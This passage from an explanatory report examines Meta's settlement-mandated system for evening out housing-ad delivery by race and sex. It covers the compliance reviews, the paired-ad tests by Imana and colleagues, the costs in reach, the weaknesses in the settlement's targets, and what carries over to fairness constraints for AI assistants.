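These are relative reductions. If 40% of ads had exceeded the limit for race, a 54% reduction would leave about 18% over it. The paper does not give the starting percentages, so the table does not show how many ads remained over the limit.

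Every result was worse in live use than in simulation. For race, the better version's reduction fell from 68% to 54%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the demands of live operation and to differences between simulated and real auctions. The live effect was still large, but the gap suggests that the many constrained policies researchers have tested only in simulation may also do worse in live use.

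Lowering bids clearly helped in both settings, but it is also the adjustment most likely to reduce how many people see an ad, and Meta's paper reports neither reach nor cost. An ad can get closer to its eligible shares by gaining impressions in the under-served group or losing them in the other, and Meta's measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What the reviewer can check

The settlement requires an outside reviewer. Meta proposed Guidehouse, which it pays, and the Justice Department consented. In its first report, Guidehouse found that 77.2% of housing ads with over 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, above the initial target of 72.2%. Its later reports confirmed that Meta had also met the higher targets that applied by then.

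For each reporting period, Guidehouse recalculates variance and coverage from the totals Meta supplies for each ad. In both 2024 reports described here, its figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts behind it. Guidehouse also ran artificial data through Meta's process, which tests the calculation method more thoroughly.

These reviews found that some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had declared as both housing and another category, such as credit. Guidehouse recalculated coverage to allow for these problems, and Meta still met every target. But Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, and Imana and colleagues point out that it received no information on costs.

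### An independent test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only the tools available to any advertiser. Declaring an ad as a housing ad switches the system on, so they ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once not, with the same budget and kind of audience. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than real housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that advertisers fail to declare.

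Each audience came from a list of 30,000 people in North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions. The two versions went to separate audiences so that they would not compete. Testing six ads three times for each attribute produced 36 pairs, 18 for race and 18 for sex.

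Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, racial variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed much less correction, because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The race result is also somewhat reassuring about Meta's inferred labels. The system corrects gaps between groups using inferred race, and the researchers found that it also reduced the gaps when they took race from voter records.

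Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. This weakens the result slightly, because it partly assumes the finding that those ads are close to the eligible shares. However, the numbers of listed people whom Meta could match to accounts gave nearly the same shares (43% Black and 45% male, compared with estimates of 42% and 45%).

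The second weakness is that the researchers inferred viewers' race from their region, because Meta does not report race. They listed only Black people from some regions and only White people from others, so regional differences in competition from other advertisers could look like racial differences. In an earlier study, they swapped the regions and found similar results, but they did not repeat that check here.

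### Employment and credit ads

Meta extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The settlement covers only housing, so Meta had no legal targets to meet for these ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad to three audiences under each declaration. The last column gives the gap from the eligible share, which they estimated at 42%.

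| How the ad was declared | Share of impressions to Black users | Racial variance |
|---|---|---|
| Not declared | 60% to 65% | 18% to 23% |
| Employment or credit | 55% to 60% | 13% to 18% |
| Housing | 43% to 44% | 1% to 2% |

For employment and credit, the system left most of the gap in place and never brought variance below 10%. The most likely explanation is that Meta allowed a larger gap where no court had set a limit, but the researchers could not see its settings. The test used only one ad, which they chose because they expected an uneven audience. Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025) records that the company replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services in January 2025, so the credit result may no longer apply.

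### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the system reduced an ad's average reach (the number of different people who saw it) by 9.8%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12% on average. Changing a bid usually changed what the advertiser paid in this test, although Meta had written in its white paper that this does not necessarily happen.

Some loss of reach is to be expected when an advertiser has a fixed budget. Suppose an ad has $20 to spend, an impression costs 1 cent in group A and 1.5 cents in group B, and every impression reaches a new person:

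| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 1,400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| With equal shares | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

Total reach falls by 11%, about as much as in the experiment, but group B's reach doubles. A fall in total reach therefore does not by itself show levelling down, in which the worse-served group gains nothing.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad and found that both groups lost exposure in four of them. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a matching number. They conclude that the system reduces variance by making impressions scarcer and more expensive.

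The evidence for levelling down by race is weaker than a count of four in six pairs would suggest, because three of those four pairs compared women with men. Losses for both sexes don't show that both racial groups lost. In the invented example, if half of each group are women, correcting the gap between A and B reduces the numbers of women and men reached from 900 to 800 each, even though group B gains. Only one of the three racial comparisons had losses for both Black and White users, and with $20 ads and separate audiences, chance could have produced a single case.

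The higher costs may also have a second cause. According to Meta's white paper, the company removes features related to protected characteristics from the models that predict clicks on housing, employment and credit ads. Declaring an ad as housing switches on the controller, but it may also make those predictions less accurate. The experiment measures the combined effect, so the controller's share could be smaller than 9.8%.

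Advertisers and users bear these costs whatever the cause. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring the system not to reduce an ad's total impressions, or changing how Meta sets prices so that it pays part of the cost. Their paper does not include a reply from Meta.

### Gaps in the settlement's terms

A system could meet the settlement's targets and still do little for the people it is meant to help, mainly because the targets count impressions instead of people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad for a home appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives half of the impressions, so the variance is zero if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, even though 100 men have seen the ad and only one woman has.

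The baseline has a similar weakness. Suppose an audience consists of 100 men who each saw 30 ads in the past month and 100 women who each saw 10. Men saw 3,000 of the 4,000 ads, so their eligible share is 75%. The system would aim to give them that share of the impressions, although they make up half of the audience.

Coverage also counts every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it has. An 81% target allows 19% of ads to miss the limit, and these could be the largest. Imana and colleagues analysed 32,867 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 and found that the largest 19% had 79% of all impressions. For the target of 61% of ads within the 5% limit, the ads allowed to miss it could have up to 90% of impressions.

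These figures show only how much the terms permit, and Meta's actual practice may differ. They also come from political ads, which may differ in size from housing ads. The limited evidence suggests that the system works better on larger ads. Meta expects this because large ads pass through more batches, and in 2024 coverage was higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. The system could still perform poorly on the very largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would settle the question.

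Finally, the targets cover sex and race separately. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, observes that the system does not protect people from discrimination based on characteristics such as disability or national origin, or on a combination of characteristics. As in the earlier example of age and sex, an ad can meet separate limits and still leave out combined groups. An ad that reaches only Black men and White women, for instance, can have zero variance for both sex and race.

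### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They ran a separate $5 campaign for each of the four groups in their audience and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign using Meta's system. They again made 36 such comparisons.

Splitting the budget reached more Black, White, female and male users in the vast majority of comparisons for each group, and at a lower cost per person because the total budget was the same. The paper gives no average for either gain. The researchers conclude that at least some of the loss of reach comes from how Meta meets the settlement, not from the aim of balanced delivery. But they did not compare splitting with an ordinary single campaign, so part of the gain could come from running four small campaigns instead of one large one.

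The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal delivery. If reaching a woman costs 2 cents and reaching a man costs 1 cent, spending $10 on each group reaches 500 women and 1,000 men. Men then make up 67% of the people reached, 17 percentage points above an equal share. To reach equal numbers, the advertiser would have to spend twice as much on women as on men.

Most housing advertisers could not use this method themselves. They often don't know the demographics of their audience, and Meta forbids them to target housing ads by sex. Meta could split budgets for them using its inferred labels, and it already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically for other purposes. But the number of campaigns would grow with the number of groups. Covering every combination of two sexes and four racial categories takes eight campaigns, and adding five age bands would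 bring the total to 40, leaving 50 cents for each from a $20 budget.

An advantage of splitting is that advertisers can see what each group receives and costs, whereas Meta's system doesn't show them how it has changed their bids or what the change cost.

### After the court's oversight

When it announced the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said the court would oversee Meta's compliance through 27 June 2026. Public reporting becomes sparse well before that date. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. Reviews every four months would have produced several more. In December 2023 Meta promised to post the reports on its own site as they came out, but in July 2026 that promise was still the last entry on its updates page.

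These records don't show whether oversight ended on schedule or whether Meta has since kept, loosened or switched off the system. If Meta no longer has binding targets for housing ads, the discouraging results for employment and credit ads are the best available guide to how the system might perform.

### What carries over to assistants

The correction is the part of Meta's design that transfers most easily. Meta did not have to retrain its whole advertising system, and the controller uses only totals by group, not each user's sex or race. An assistant with a few possible actions could use a similar controller. For instance, the salt-reduction app could raise or lower a participant's chance of a reminder according to which group had recently received too few. A chatbot that writes free text has no bid to adjust, so it would need to adjust something else, such as the choice among several finished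 replies.

The losses in Meta's case come largely from an auction with fixed budgets, where reaching one person leaves less money to reach another. An assistant that allocates counsellors' time faces a similar trade-off, but a chatbot usually doesn't. The 9.8% loss of reach is therefore not a useful estimate of how much a constraint would reduce a chatbot's performance.

Equal exposure is also a weaker goal for an assistant than for housing ads. Seeing an ad is a benefit if people can't apply for a home they have never heard of. A chatbot already replies to everyone, but groups differ in how useful the replies are. Meta's measure would detect no disparity if two groups received the same number of replies but one group's were wrong.

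The choice between counting people and counting events matters just as much for assistants. Suppose a group has 100 members. Ten of them each have 81 successful conversations with a chatbot, and the other 90 each try it once, get a useless answer and leave. The chatbot succeeds in 810 of 900 conversations, or 90%, but for only 10% of the people. An operator could therefore meet a fairness limit measured by conversation while failing most of the group.

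Imana and colleagues could measure the effect of Meta's system because any advertiser can turn it on by declaring an ad as housing. Assistants do not normally let outsiders turn a fairness constraint on or off. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's replies to different users, as the audits described earlier did, but they cannot tell how much a constraint has narrowed a gap, or what it has made worse, unless the operator lets them run the same requests with and without it.
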